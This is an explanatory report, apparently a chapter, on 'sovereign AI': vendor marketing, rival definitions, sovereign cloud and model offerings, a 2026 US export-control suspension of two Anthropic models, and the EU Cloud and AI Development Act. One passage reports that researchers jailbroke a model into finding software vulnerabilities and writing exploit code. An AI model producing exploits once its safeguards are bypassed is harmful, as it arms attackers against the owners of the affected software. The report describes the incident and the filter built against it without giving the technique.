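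A coalition at the UN's Internet Governance Forum published a volume on AI sovereignty a month before the Paris speech, so the idea did not start with Nvidia. But *Sovereign remedies* (Ray, 2025), an issue brief from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, dates the term's popularity to Huang's appearance in Dubai. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava et al., 2026), a study from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), calls Nvidia a primary driver and beneficiary of the term, and cites reports that sovereign AI accounts for roughly $30 billion, or 14%, of the company's revenue. Nvidia also needs new customers, because its biggest buyers, the large American cloud companies, are designing their own chips. The Economist's *Nvidia's lucrative new Artificial Intelligence customers are foreign governments* adds that Huang's name for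 the data centres, "AI factories", appealed to politicians' fondness for manufacturing. Nvidia's argument may still be right, but the company gains from any definition of sovereignty that begins with buying chips.

The pitch has since become more flexible. In July 2026 Nvidia listed five elements of a national strategy: making AI an economic and security priority, training workers, training models on local data, supporting domestic AI companies, and building locally owned AI factories (Tarre, 2026, *Nvidia pitches national AI factories for governments*). By September Huang was saying that each country should decide which parts of the technology chain to build (IANS, 2026, *Countries must build their own AI capacity*). *Nvidia's CEO wants every country to build its own AI* (Basu, 2026) describes Huang travelling around Europe in October with a "multibillion-dollar checkbook".

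A later version of the Dubai post on Nvidia's blog is titled "Every Country Needs AI" and replaces "sovereign AI" in the text with "AI adapted for each country". But the company still used the term in May 2026, when its developer site, *Sovereign AI*, described how telecoms operators build "sovereign AI factories".

### Competing definitions

Nvidia formally defines sovereign AI, in Lee's *What Is Sovereign AI?*, as a nation's ability to produce AI "using its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks". Almost no country could meet this definition if it were taken literally, since infrastructure includes chips and nearly every country imports them, usually from Nvidia. In practice, Nvidia seems to mean that the country, or a firm based there, owns the data centre.

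*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Brookings Institution and the Brussels think tank CEPS, defines AI sovereignty as a "spectrum of strategies" that help a country decide for itself how to deploy and use AI. It rejects self-sufficiency as a goal because a country would have to reproduce every layer of the AI stack, from minerals and energy up to applications, which even the United States and China have not done. China refines most of the critical minerals, American companies design the leading chips, Taiwan makes them with Dutch and Japanese equipment, and South Korea supplies much of the memory.

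They recommend "managed interdependence" instead. For each layer, a government asks whether a disruption there would hold back the rest of the stack, and whether policy could improve its position within three to five years. It also asks whether real alternatives to the supplier exist and, if not, whether contracts or technical design could reduce the risk.

Ray defines sovereign AI by its goals. The system should obey the law, create value for the host economy, protect functions critical to national security, and fit the country's political and constitutional values. Foreign companies may help if the result meets these conditions. Ray also treats sovereignty as a principle for states rather than individuals or communities, which leaves out the claims of Indigenous peoples. The UN forum's coalition went further and asked that a country be able to "understand, muster and develop" AI systems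 while keeping control and self-determination over them.

After surveying the market, Meinhardt and colleagues concluded that the concept of sovereign AI remains "systematically underspecified". Some people mean self-sufficiency, which the researchers consider practically impossible, and others mean more say over parts of the supply chain. The researchers define the concept as a state's capacity to act deliberately and make independent decisions about developing, using and governing AI.

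Because these definitions differ, the label "sovereign AI" gives very little information about who controls a system. Suppose a health ministry uses an American company's closed model in a domestic data centre, with instructions to answer in the national language and follow national medical guidelines. Ray could call this sovereign AI if the arrangement is lawful, secure and benefits the local economy. Tanner and colleagues would place it somewhere on the spectrum. The UN coalition's definition would probably exclude it, because the ministry cannot inspect the model or keep it if the contract ends. It also fails Nvidia's definition, because the country did not produce the AI.

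Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, have tried to make the idea precise. Both work for the consulting firm Accenture but wrote in a personal capacity. They score a country between 0 and 1 on data (*D*), computing infrastructure (*C*), control over models (*M*) and normative alignment (*N*), meaning local languages, values and cultural priorities. Sovereignty is the weighted sum

*S* = *w*<sub>D</sub>*D* + *w*<sub>C</sub>*C* + *w*<sub>M</sub>*M* + *w*<sub>N</sub>*N*,

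where the weights add up to 1 and express what the government cares about. Take an imaginary country with good archives and a well-adapted model but few chips, so that *D* = 0.8, *C* = 0.2, *M* = 0.3 and *N* = 0.9. A culture minister who chooses weights of 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 gets a sovereignty score of 0.68. A defence minister who prefers 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 gets 0.42 for the same country.

Spending raises each score with diminishing returns. For data, *D* = 1 − e<sup>−*ax*</sup>, where *x* is the money spent and *a* measures how well the country turns money into capacity. If *a* is 1 per billion dollars, the first billion raises *D* from 0 to 0.63, but the second raises it only to 0.86. Control over models also gets a bonus proportional to *D* × *C*, where *C* is the score for computing power, so a country with excellent data but no computing power gets no bonus.

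Singh and Sengupta conclude that complete openness or complete isolation is rarely the best policy, but their equations support this less strongly than it seems. They assume that the benefits of openness level off while the risks keep growing at a constant rate, which makes a compromise likely from the start. Other values for the benefits and risks would favour one extreme or the other. Openness also has no effect on the four scores, so importing chips cannot raise a country's computing score, even though most countries get their computing power this way. The formula is more useful for making a government state its priorities.

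### How governments put it

Official documents use the language of sovereignty for different purposes. Canada's "Sovereign AI Compute Strategy" is about industry, and presents investment in domestic infrastructure as the way to "ensure that Canada stays competitive" (quoted in Yew, Creasey and colleagues, *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, 2026). The African Union's 2024 Continental AI Strategy, which Ray quotes, is about politics and culture, against a history of colonial rule. It warns that outside influence from foreign AI "may undermine national sovereignty, Pan-Africanism values and civil liberties".

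The United States, by contrast, wants other countries to use its technology. Its 2025 National Security Strategy, quoted by Tanner and colleagues, aims to ensure that "U.S. technology and U.S. standards" in AI and other fields "drive the world forward". Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 seeks to have allies build on American technology. If this policy succeeded, it would increase the dependence that other countries' sovereignty strategies are meant to reduce.

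In the *Fortune* newsletter *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice*, Gordon (2026) finds a rough regional pattern. Europeans mostly want to keep personal data at home, while governments in the Middle East and much of Asia want a domestic industry. Smaller economies fear that a foreign supplier will cut them off.

### Which layers does each motive require?

Tanner and colleagues identify four motives for sovereign AI: security, economic gain, influence over international rules, and a fit with local language, law and values. The table shows the least control that would serve each aim. It separates law from language and culture because they require control of different things.

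| Motive | Energy and chips | Data centres and cloud | Data | Models | Applications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security: critical systems keep running and secrets stay secret | Reliable power and chips already installed; a dependable source of new ones | Full control | Full control | A copy of the weights that nobody can withdraw | Full control |
| Economy: domestic firms earn more from AI | Affordable access | Affordable access | Control of data that give local firms an advantage | The right to build on them | Strong domestic firms |
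| Law: national rules work in practice | None | Jurisdiction over the operator, and no conflicting foreign law | Jurisdiction | Power to inspect them and order changes | Jurisdiction |
| Language and culture: AI knows the country and its languages well | None | None, though someone must supply computing time | A say over texts and recordings | Power to adapt them and decide how they answer | A say over uses such as schoolbooks |

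Security is the most demanding goal, but it does not require a country to have its own chip factory. If exports stopped tomorrow, chips already in a national data centre would keep working, so the country would have a few years to find another supplier. Until then, it could not easily replace its chips or add to them.

An economic strategy can succeed with much less. Tanner and colleagues think most countries have the best chance of creating local value in applications, where knowledge of a particular hospital system or tax code matters more than size. A country may also do well from a single layer, as the Netherlands does with ASML, which dominates the market for the machines that make the most advanced chips. It is less clear that a country would profit much from owning an average data centre full of imported chips.

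Legally, sovereignty depends on which country's courts can give orders to the operator. Storing the data within the country does not determine this, as in the case of the ministry's files in an American company's cloud.

Language and culture require the least local hardware, because moving a model's chips to Nairobi does not improve its Swahili. The important questions are who supplies the text and who decides how the model answers, and the computing time can be rented. Pak-Sun Ting, founder of the Hong Kong company Votee AI, told Gordon that it had trained its Cantonese model for about $250,000. Ting has an interest in making such projects look affordable, but the figure suggests that Huang was right about cost, at least for a modest model. It also undermines Huang's sales argument, which uses a cultural aim to justify buying infrastructure that the aim mostly doesn't need.

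International influence is not tied to any one layer of the AI stack. Singapore, for example, is seeking it through a testing framework and joint safety work with other countries rather than through a frontier model.

### What companies sell under the name

An *AI factory* is a data centre for AI that Nvidia has designed in advance, with chips, networking and software included, so the buyer doesn't have to assemble them separately. In some cases it can be installed within 90 days. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 25 countries with such projects by June 2026, among them Ecuador, Armenia and Vietnam. The local owner is often a telecoms company, such as Telconet in Ecuador. Nvidia also offers software called NeMo for building models, a family of open-weight models called Nemotron, and training for local staff.

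These projects have given some local developers their first real access to advanced chips. But the supply still depends on the US government, whose export controls delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. Buyers who later switch to AMD or Intel chips may also have to rewrite a lot of code.

Microsoft, Google and Amazon offer several forms of *sovereign cloud*. In the simplest, the American company runs everything but adds technical limits, such as keeping data in one region or letting the customer hold the encryption keys. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their European services, and to pay compensation if they disclose data in breach of EU privacy law. Meinhardt and colleagues observe that, by making such promises, the companies concede that American law still applies to these services.

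A stronger form puts a local company in charge of the cloud service. In France, the defence group Thales is the majority owner of S3NS, which runs on Google's technology, while French telecoms and IT firms own Bleu, which runs on Microsoft's. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud has separate infrastructure and staff who live in the EU, but Amazon still owns it through German subsidiaries, so it gives less legal protection. Meinhardt and colleagues think the partner-run clouds protect against American data requests, though the operators still depend on American software.

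For defence and intelligence work, the same companies offer clouds disconnected from their global networks and, in some cases, from the internet. Local staff with security clearance run these clouds. Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how complete the separation is in practice.

In May 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched *OpenAI for Countries*, which offers governments help with data centres, education and adapting ChatGPT to local needs. Meinhardt and colleagues found 18 such partnerships in June 2026. About half involved Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, and six dealt only with education. Iceland provided language data in return for access.

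OpenAI sells access rather than ownership, and argues that most countries cannot realistically have an independent model. A partner country can customise the service but cannot inspect or retrain the underlying model. OpenAI presents the programme as "democratic AI" in competition with China, yet its first major Stargate partner abroad was the United Arab Emirates, which the democracy monitor Freedom House rates "not free". OpenAI says working with such governments may make them more liberal. It has also shelved its British Stargate project without needing Britain's consent.

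Other companies supply *models that run on the customer's own machines*. MeetKai, an American firm that calls itself "the Sovereign AI Company", sells software that a country can train on its own data and run entirely in local data centres. A country can do much the same with open-weight models, without a full-service supplier. Running a model locally gives the customer the most day-to-day control, but the model may come from anywhere. In September 2026, for example, the Saudi state-backed company Humain presented an Arabic model that the Chinese developer MiniMax had built for it.

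### What the buyer gets in the Microsoft–G42 deal

The 2024 partnership between Microsoft and G42, an Emirati AI group with close ties to the state, divides control by contract. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UAE keeps ownership of the physical infrastructure through G42, while Microsoft has operational control, provides the cloud services and takes on compliance duties under an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". The UAE has therefore ceded many decisions about governance, compliance and security to an American company.

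In return, the UAE gets advanced computing on its own territory much sooner than it could have built it alone. This gives it a valuable asset and some bargaining power, but its power to change or stop the service is closer to a landlord's than an operator's. If the partnership ended, the UAE would presumably keep the buildings and equipment but need someone else to run the service.

Nvidia's software terms leave the buyer with more control, since a country can run its own models on its own machines. NeMo is open source, but using it in a working service requires a licence, which Yew and colleagues found started at $4,500 per chip per year. At that rate, licences for a national data centre with 5,000 chips would cost $22.5 million a year.

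### The comparison with oil

Yew and colleagues argue that companies that sell sovereignty get to define it. They examined posts tagged "sovereign" on Nvidia's blog from 2019 to December 2025, along with material from the three big cloud companies and from the model developers Meta, Cohere and Hugging Face. They sorted the companies' promises by Krasner's four kinds of sovereignty. Marketing for sovereign clouds, for example, appeals both to control over data crossing borders and to Europe's standing as an economic power. In each case the company turns a political question about who should decide into a technical one, about encryption or the location of a server, that its products can address. Those products don't settle whether a country should give its land and electricity to a data centre.

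The promises can also conflict. Nvidia sells "sovereign AI" to governments, but it also offers businesses "self-sovereign AI", partly as a way to cope with government scrutiny. A bank might therefore use Nvidia's products to keep a ministry out of its AI systems, even if that ministry is also an Nvidia customer.

The paper's main comparison is with Middle Eastern oil in the twentieth century. American and European companies worked there under concessions, which gave them exclusive rights over land in return for payments to the government. Aramco, then an American company, called its business in Saudi Arabia a "partnership" and hired historians and political scientists to describe its part in modernising the country. These histories also helped the monarchy by supporting its claims to territory. Yew and colleagues see a similar exchange today, in which Nvidia writes of partnership and national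 leadership in AI, governments look modern, and the company gains support for its demands, such as its call for Japan to generate more electricity.

Yew and colleagues compare cloud companies' "sovereignty controls", such as encryption, to the formulas for calculating royalties that the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, now BP, proposed in Iran in response to disputes over profits and labour. Negotiators could then argue about the formula without discussing British control of the oil. Similarly, sovereignty controls reassure customers about their data, but the cloud company can still cut off the service and remains subject to American law.

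Formal ownership did not solve the problem either. New contracts in the 1970s gave oil-producing countries more authority on paper, but a country that could not examine a company's operations might have only "token authority" over the company. The companies had trained local workers to operate equipment but kept most engineering and research elsewhere. Nvidia says it has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India, which raises the question of whether they learned mostly about AI in general or about Nvidia's products.

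National pride could also override workers' interests. Iranian politicians repeatedly demanded more Iranian managers, but joined the oil companies in treating independent unions as a threat to the nation. Yew and colleagues draw a parallel with the slogan that AI should leave no language behind, because the people who label and rank text for multilingual models do not always share in the benefit. Scale AI paid $21.55 an hour for work in German and $1.43 for work in Telugu, a major language of southern India.

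The parallel about expertise is the most convincing of these, because the history shows what happened after ownership changed hands. The one about marketing is weaker, since companies in every industry call their customers partners. The study is based mostly on promotional material, so it can show what companies promise but not how often buyers end up worse off.

Yew and colleagues admit that the analogy with oil is imperfect. Oil companies paid for a resource that the country already had, whereas AI companies offer to create one. Oil also exists only in certain places, while sellers present AI as something any country can develop. Yew and colleagues respond that the offer looks generous but can hide what the supplier takes in return, such as data from people's use of the system. They do not judge whether countries should join sovereign AI projects.

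Seizing assets would also give a government less bargaining power in AI than in oil. A government that nationalised its oil wells still had the oil, but one that seized an AI factory would own chips that soon become outdated and would have to go back to the same supplier for new ones. However, a government buying AI today can choose among more cloud and model suppliers than Iran had for its oil industry in the 1930s.

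One of the paper's two proposals is to measure technology transfer. After its nationalisation, Aramco began scoring its suppliers on how much they trained Saudis, did research in the country and paid in Saudi salaries. A similar score for AI could distinguish training in one company's tools from skills that work with any supplier. It could also record where a model runs, how much access local institutions have to it, and whether they can modify it without the vendor's software. Yew and colleagues do not say how to weight these factors, and a supplier could raise a score based on training by running many short courses. But a ministry could already include the questions about access and modification in a tender.

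The other proposal is to trace data as a resource. It draws on a 1962 UN resolution that gave peoples permanent sovereignty over their natural wealth, to be used for national development and the people's well-being. Huang has also compared data to a natural resource that countries should not export for others to refine. Yew and colleagues point out that this comparison covers only data the country already has, while people create more whenever they use the system. They want contracts to list this new data as an asset and trace it to its final use, and communities to have a say in how the system uses their energy. Contracts can record who receives a set of conversations and for what purpose. It is much harder to determine what those conversations contributed to a model after it has been trained on them, so tracing would work best before training.

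### Does buying in parts give a small country more choice?

A country that cannot build its own AI stack may still be better off with several foreign suppliers than with one. Meinhardt and colleagues found that few of the smaller companies selling sovereign AI use the term to mean fully domestic AI. Most build on foreign technology and offer customers a way to spread their dependence across several suppliers, which the researchers call "strategic diversification". Gordon similarly suggests that sovereignty in AI may be "less about control and more about choice".

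In a country of two million people, the telecoms company might buy Nvidia chips. The government could run a French or Chinese open-weight model on them for routine work, adapt it with text from the national library, and pay an American company for a frontier model for harder tasks. Any of these suppliers could disrupt some of these services, but none could shut down everything at once. Small states can also bargain together. An AI guide written by Singapore and Rwanda for the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 countries, recommends pooling demand and talent.

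This answers part of the criticism, because a government that buys components separately can decide for itself which dependence worries it most, instead of accepting a supplier's definition. The argument is much weaker for complete packages from a single company, which Meinhardt and colleagues also think may deepen lock-in. They therefore disagree with Yew and colleagues less than the two groups' tone suggests.

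The advice to accept some dependence suits the companies that countries would depend on. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business have funded Stanford HAI, and one of the study's authors is a consultant to Google. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings. Both institutions say donors do not influence their findings, and the Stanford study criticises its funders' products at some length.

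A more serious difficulty is that suppliers that look independent may rely on the same companies further down the stack. All the smaller firms in the Stanford survey had notable foreign dependencies, including Nvidia's chip designs, Taiwanese chip manufacturing, Microsoft's cloud and models from foreign laboratories. The imaginary country could replace its French model with a Chinese one in a few weeks. But if it lost access to Nvidia's chips, the most likely replacements would also come from American companies, under the same export controls.

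## Can a country lose access to foreign AI models, and how have governments responded?

A country can lose access to a foreign AI model within hours. American export controls on AI had mostly concerned chips until 12 June 2026, when the US government applied them to two models from Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude chatbot. The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer, including Americans, for nearly three weeks. The shutdown gave governments that wanted sovereign AI because they feared losing access a real example to cite, although it supports some of their plans much better than others.

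### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strict safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few partners working on defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on the Friday, Anthropic received a government directive. It barred all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", from accessing either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

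Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had suspended the models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Willison (2026), a programmer, had a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. Fable last replied at 9:57 that evening, Washington time. The next attempt, at 9:59, returned an error message recommending Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that the order did not cover. Foreign customers who heard about the order therefore had less than five hours to prepare.

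*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The order could apply to foreigners inside the United States because American law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export. The firm also warned that many companies use models indirectly through other software, such as a coding tool that automatically sends requests to the newest version. A hospital in Madrid, for example, might have depended on Fable without knowing it.

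Later in June, OpenAI released a new model on a limited basis, and only in the United States. This did not interrupt anyone's service, but it left foreign customers behind American ones.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a set of American organisations. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, rescinded the controls on 30 June. Access returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* links the decision to Anthropic's security commitments to give the government more early access to powerful new models, tell it about serious misuse, and set aside computing power for government tests.

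### What the government left unexplained

The directive cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of bypassing a model's safeguards. The source was a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If these tests are right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could still get from Moonshot. Anthropic also trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but wrongly blocks ordinary coding requests more often. Customers abroad therefore regained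 access to a slightly more restrictive service, on terms Anthropic had worked out with the American government.

Nearly all of this is Anthropic's account, and the company had an interest in downplaying the danger. The Commerce Department may have known more than it told Anthropic. But the reported reason does not explain why the order depended on nationality, since Americans can use a jailbreak as easily as foreigners can. A ban on foreign use would make more sense if officials were worried about other countries having the model's abilities at all, but Anthropic does not report that officials told it so.

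It is also unclear why allies received no exemption. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but by Anthropic's account the directive treated British users like any other foreigners. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts, and that it had not followed such a process here.

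### A change from promoting exports

The order was hard to reconcile with the American policy of getting allies to build on American AI. A July 2025 executive order had directed the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete packages of American chips, models and applications. Less than a year later, the department stopped foreigners from using two of the country's best models.

A government can consistently promote most exports and restrict a few that it considers dangerous. But foreign buyers could not have known that Fable would be among the few. It was on general sale on Friday afternoon and banned for them by the evening. A foreign ministry deciding whether to build a service on an American model now has to allow for a sudden ban, even if American officials sincerely want its business.

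The order strengthened an argument already under way in Brussels. A legal commentary on Mondaq says the suspension gave the sovereignty agenda "a salience that no policy communication could have manufactured". But the policy predated the order. The European Commission had published its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days earlier. The Council of the European Union's *Notice of Meeting and Provisional Agenda* (2026), dated 10 June, already listed the 16 June meeting at which the Commission was to present its main proposal to member states' officials.

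### The EU's Technological Sovereignty Package

The package covers chips, AI, cloud computing and open-source software. It includes two draft laws, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, a summary of the main proposal. One revises the EU's Chips Act. The other, the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), responds to the weakness of European cloud companies, whose share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. Three foreign companies hold over 70% of that market. The Commission warned that "unilateral decisions by third-country actors" could disrupt services in Europe. A little over a week later, such a decision disrupted services there.

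Much of the Act is about building European capacity. It aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, partly through special zones where permits may take no more than twelve months. It also sets "grand challenges" for research, including the development of European frontier models. Public bodies could share their own cloud services through a common network, and governments would aim to make a quarter of their cloud and AI purchases from innovative small and medium-sized companies.

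The strongest measures concern what public bodies may buy. The Act sets four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services. These resemble the scale the Commission used for its own cloud tender in 2025, but they would bind public buyers throughout the EU. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2026) lists what a supplier must show at each level. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

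*Level 1* requires the supplier to be established in the EU and to keep its equipment and its customers' data there, unless the customer explicitly asks otherwise. The supplier must also meet current cybersecurity standards and name its subcontractors. Technical support may come from outside the EU under certain safeguards. The supplier may have a foreign parent company, but not one from a country that makes companies report software flaws to the authorities before the flaws are known to have been exploited. China has such a rule, so this condition would probably exclude Chinese suppliers. Suppliers assess themselves, and a national authority then checks the evidence, except for small and medium-sized companies. Level 1 does not require a service to keep running if a foreign government orders it to stop.

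At *Level 2*, the supplier must also pay for an independent audit, which an auditor reviews every year. Staff and technical support must be in the EU. Data generated by using the service may not be used to train an AI system that a foreign company or state operates. The supplier also has to list its software components, allow source code audits of foreign components that affect security, and have a plan for replacing them if the vendor fails or its government imposes restrictions.

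A foreign-owned company can reach level 2 only if it shows that neither its parent nor its parent's government can read customers' data, interrupt the service or make the company apply foreign sanctions. An American subsidiary would probably struggle to prove this, since Microsoft France's legal director could not give such a guarantee about data in 2025. The outcome will depend largely on how strict the auditors are.

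*Level 3* excludes foreign-controlled companies and requires staff to be EU citizens, but the Commission may admit companies from an "associated" country that meets six conditions. The country must protect personal data adequately and must not claim access to other data in ways that conflict with EU law. It must not be able to force a supplier to cut off a service or enforce the country's sanctions, and it must have no measures that impede the supply of advanced technology. European cloud companies must be able to sell in its market and bid for its public contracts. The directive of 12 June is an obvious argument against admitting the United States.

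*Level 4* allows no exceptions for foreign-controlled companies, requires the highest grade of cybersecurity certificate, and bars any foreign company or state from controlling how the software develops. A French-owned cloud that runs on Microsoft's software, such as Bleu, might therefore qualify for level 3 but not level 4.

Level 1 would be the minimum for ordinary public contracts. For anything higher, each government would first have to identify the public services that help preserve "public order", in areas such as energy, transport, health, policing, border control, justice and defence, and then choose level 2, 3 or 4 for each. A town's library catalogue would presumably stay at level 1, and the most sensitive defence systems should need level 4. The Commission would set the method and could overrule a government's choice.

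Buyers could also depart from the rules if no recognised service met their needs, if a similar tender had drawn no suitable bids in the past year, or if compliance cost too much. The Belgian law firm Eubelius points out that the Act sets no threshold for excessive cost, whereas under another recent EU proposal a cost difference above 25% is presumed disproportionate. A ministry that prefers its American supplier might use this exception to keep it.

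### Is the Act too weak, too strict or too vague?

Some critics complain that the Act leaves "sovereignty" undefined. The Commission's explanatory text says that sovereignty goes beyond data transfers and includes "operational autonomy", and in practice the four levels serve as a definition. But the Commission could amend the levels unless Parliament or the Council objected, so what counts as sovereign could change without a new law. EPRS's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, instead uses a definition from the Commission's research centre: the capacity for "strategic independence in the digital domain" while staying open to global networks. A buyer could not use this definition to decide whether an American-owned cloud qualifies as sovereign.

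The most detailed criticism is that the Act would preserve the status quo. Irion (2026) and Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future make this criticism in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*. About 70% of public-sector activities would fall under level 1 and escape the detailed risk assessment. Level 2 leaves room for "sovereign clouds" that involve the large American companies. Irion and Warso also fear that the levels will become a ceiling, because a public body whose work does not affect public order could have trouble asking for more than level 1.

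Irion and Warso also object that the levels ignore hardware. Level 4 of the new Act is attainable, unlike the top level of the 2025 framework, partly because the Commission no longer counts imported chips. They want the levels to cover chips and other critical hardware, purchases from several suppliers to be the default, and an independent board to coordinate oversight instead of the Commission, which they consider exposed to geopolitical pressure. That exposure matters most for the list of associated countries, since the Commission could have to decide whether to admit the United States during a trade dispute.

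Foreign companies have the opposite complaint. Five days after the proposal appeared, business associations from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote to EU ministers, appealing to Europe's record of openness (CCIA, *Joint statement by international industry associations*, 2026). EPRS reports that several mostly non-EU groups consider the proposal discriminatory. Both sides have a point, because Levels 3 and 4 deliberately discriminate by ownership, but most public contracts would never need them.

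The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* shows that the Commission's own reviewers doubted the proposal's preparation and gave a negative second opinion before letting it proceed. Even then, they wanted the costs of moving to new suppliers shown more clearly.

The levels may also fail to cover AI models, because they grade cloud services and their rules on software borrow a legal definition that refers to computer code. A model's weights are numbers, so a foreign model offered inside a European cloud may not count as a software component that needs a replacement plan. In that case, a service with a level 2 certificate could still suddenly lose its chatbot.

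### Where the Act stands

Parliament and the Council must agree on the text. In July the Socialist group chose the Italian MEP Nicola Zingaretti to follow the Act on its behalf (Magenta, *Zingaretti appointed S&D rapporteur on the European regulation on cloud computing*, 2026). MEPs say the Act should give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its industry grow (Euronews, *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure*, 2026). The Council's working party took up the proposal in June, and on 18 November EPRS still listed it as legislation in progress.

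Parliament's draft report has raised the question of how the Act should treat private companies. Under the Commission's version, private operators in critical sectors may assess their own risks, and the Commission could later require some of them to do so. Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements* describes industry concern that the Act's sovereignty requirements will become mandatory for such operators. Connect Europe (2026), which represents large telecoms companies, supports the Act but wants these requirements to be "ambitious but proportionate". Its members hope to sell cloud services under the Act, but may also have to change their own suppliers.

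If adopted, the Act would apply a year after entering into force, and governments would have to complete their risk assessments within that year. A public body required to change suppliers would then get up to twelve more months, so a ministry could keep its present supplier for about two years. The News International's *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, says that governments and regulated industries have already begun to consider sovereignty when they award cloud contracts.

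### Canada and Britain

Canada and Britain also had sovereignty programmes before June 2026, but these rely more on investment than on rules for buyers. Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, launched in 2024, is worth about C$2 billion. Up to half is for public supercomputers, up to C$700 million supports private data centres, and up to C$300 million helps smaller companies pay for computing time. The strategy would not have restored access to Fable, because Canada did not have the model's weights, but it would have given Canadian companies somewhere to run another model.

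Britain's Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million, mainly to support British AI companies and increase the country's stake in frontier AI. If it works, other countries will depend on a British company for something important, and Britain will have more to bargain with when one of its suppliers is under pressure. This could take many years and might fail. But that bargaining power could matter more than a data centre, because only Washington could grant an exemption from an order like the one in June.

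### What would have kept a service running?

The table shows what different precautions would have done for the Slovenian tax office on the night of 12 June if it had used Fable to check and repair its software.

| Precaution | Would the work have continued? | Loss of capability | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A Slovenian model trained from scratch, on Slovenian servers | Yes | Probably large | A small country can hardly afford a frontier model |
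| Open weights already downloaded, with chips to run them | Yes | Moderate, and small for some tasks | Someone has to maintain and test the system |
| Another American model | Yes, since the order named only two | Small | A wider order could cover it too |
| A model from a company outside the United States | Yes | Depends on the company | Another government has power over it |
| A treaty with the United States | Only if Washington honoured it that night | None | Disputes take much longer than an outage |

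A commercial sovereign cloud would have helped only if its operator had held a copy of the model's weights and been free to keep using them. Anthropic does not give customers copies of its models' weights.

In practice, being able to switch to another American model would have been enough. Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed available, and Fable had been on sale for only three days, so probably few services depended on it heavily. The episode proves that the United States is able and willing to cut off a model without warning. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if Europe lost all American models after years of building on them.

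A backup is usually better than a replacement. Suppose the tax office gives a model the same number of tasks every day. The frontier model completes 90 in every 100, and a weaker model on the office's own servers completes 80. If the office uses only the weaker model, it completes 10 fewer tasks in every 100 all year. If it uses the frontier model and switches to the weaker one during a 19-day suspension, the average loss over the year is 10 × 19/365, or about 0.5 in every 100. Even with no backup, the loss is 90 × 19/365, or about 4.7. Using the weaker model all year would be better than having no backup only if the suspension lasted more than 40 days.

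This reasoning works for tasks that can wait, but not for an ambulance service, which cannot make up later for calls it misses during a suspension. It also leaves out the cost of maintaining a backup, which may need its own chips, tests and staff training. A supplier's government may also gain influence just by threatening to cut off access, if the threat is believable. For critical services, the case for keeping a copy of the weights on local machines is therefore strong even if suspensions are rare.

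The next order could also be harder on foreigners. In June Anthropic cut off Americans too, because it could not tell which users were foreign, and their complaints presumably added to the pressure for a quick settlement. Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to consider controls based on users' nationality. Once suppliers have these, a government can bar foreigners without cutting off its own citizens, which would make such an order easier to impose and maintain.

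### Why a model tuned for culture does not solve this

Adapting a model to a country's language and customs doesn't protect access to it, although supply risk is often part of the case for a national language model. If Slovenia had adapted a closed American model to write better Slovenian, an order against the original could have cut off the adapted version too. An open-weight model stored in Ljubljana would have kept running whether or not anyone had adapted it.

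A national model may also be bad at the work that stopped when access was lost. The tax office in the example needs help with faulty code. A small model that writes elegant Slovenian and can answer questions about the country's poets could be of little use for that, while a Chinese open-weight model that isn't specialized for Slovenia might do it well.

Cultural tuning matters when a service communicates with the public. A backup model that answers pensioners in clumsy Slovenian, or confuses Slovenian tax rules with German ones, keeps the service running but serves people badly. A government could then have good reason to adapt its backup to the local language and law. It would still need to check that the backup can take over, for example by switching off the foreign model for a day and seeing which services stop.

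## Which national language models have been built, and what makes them national?

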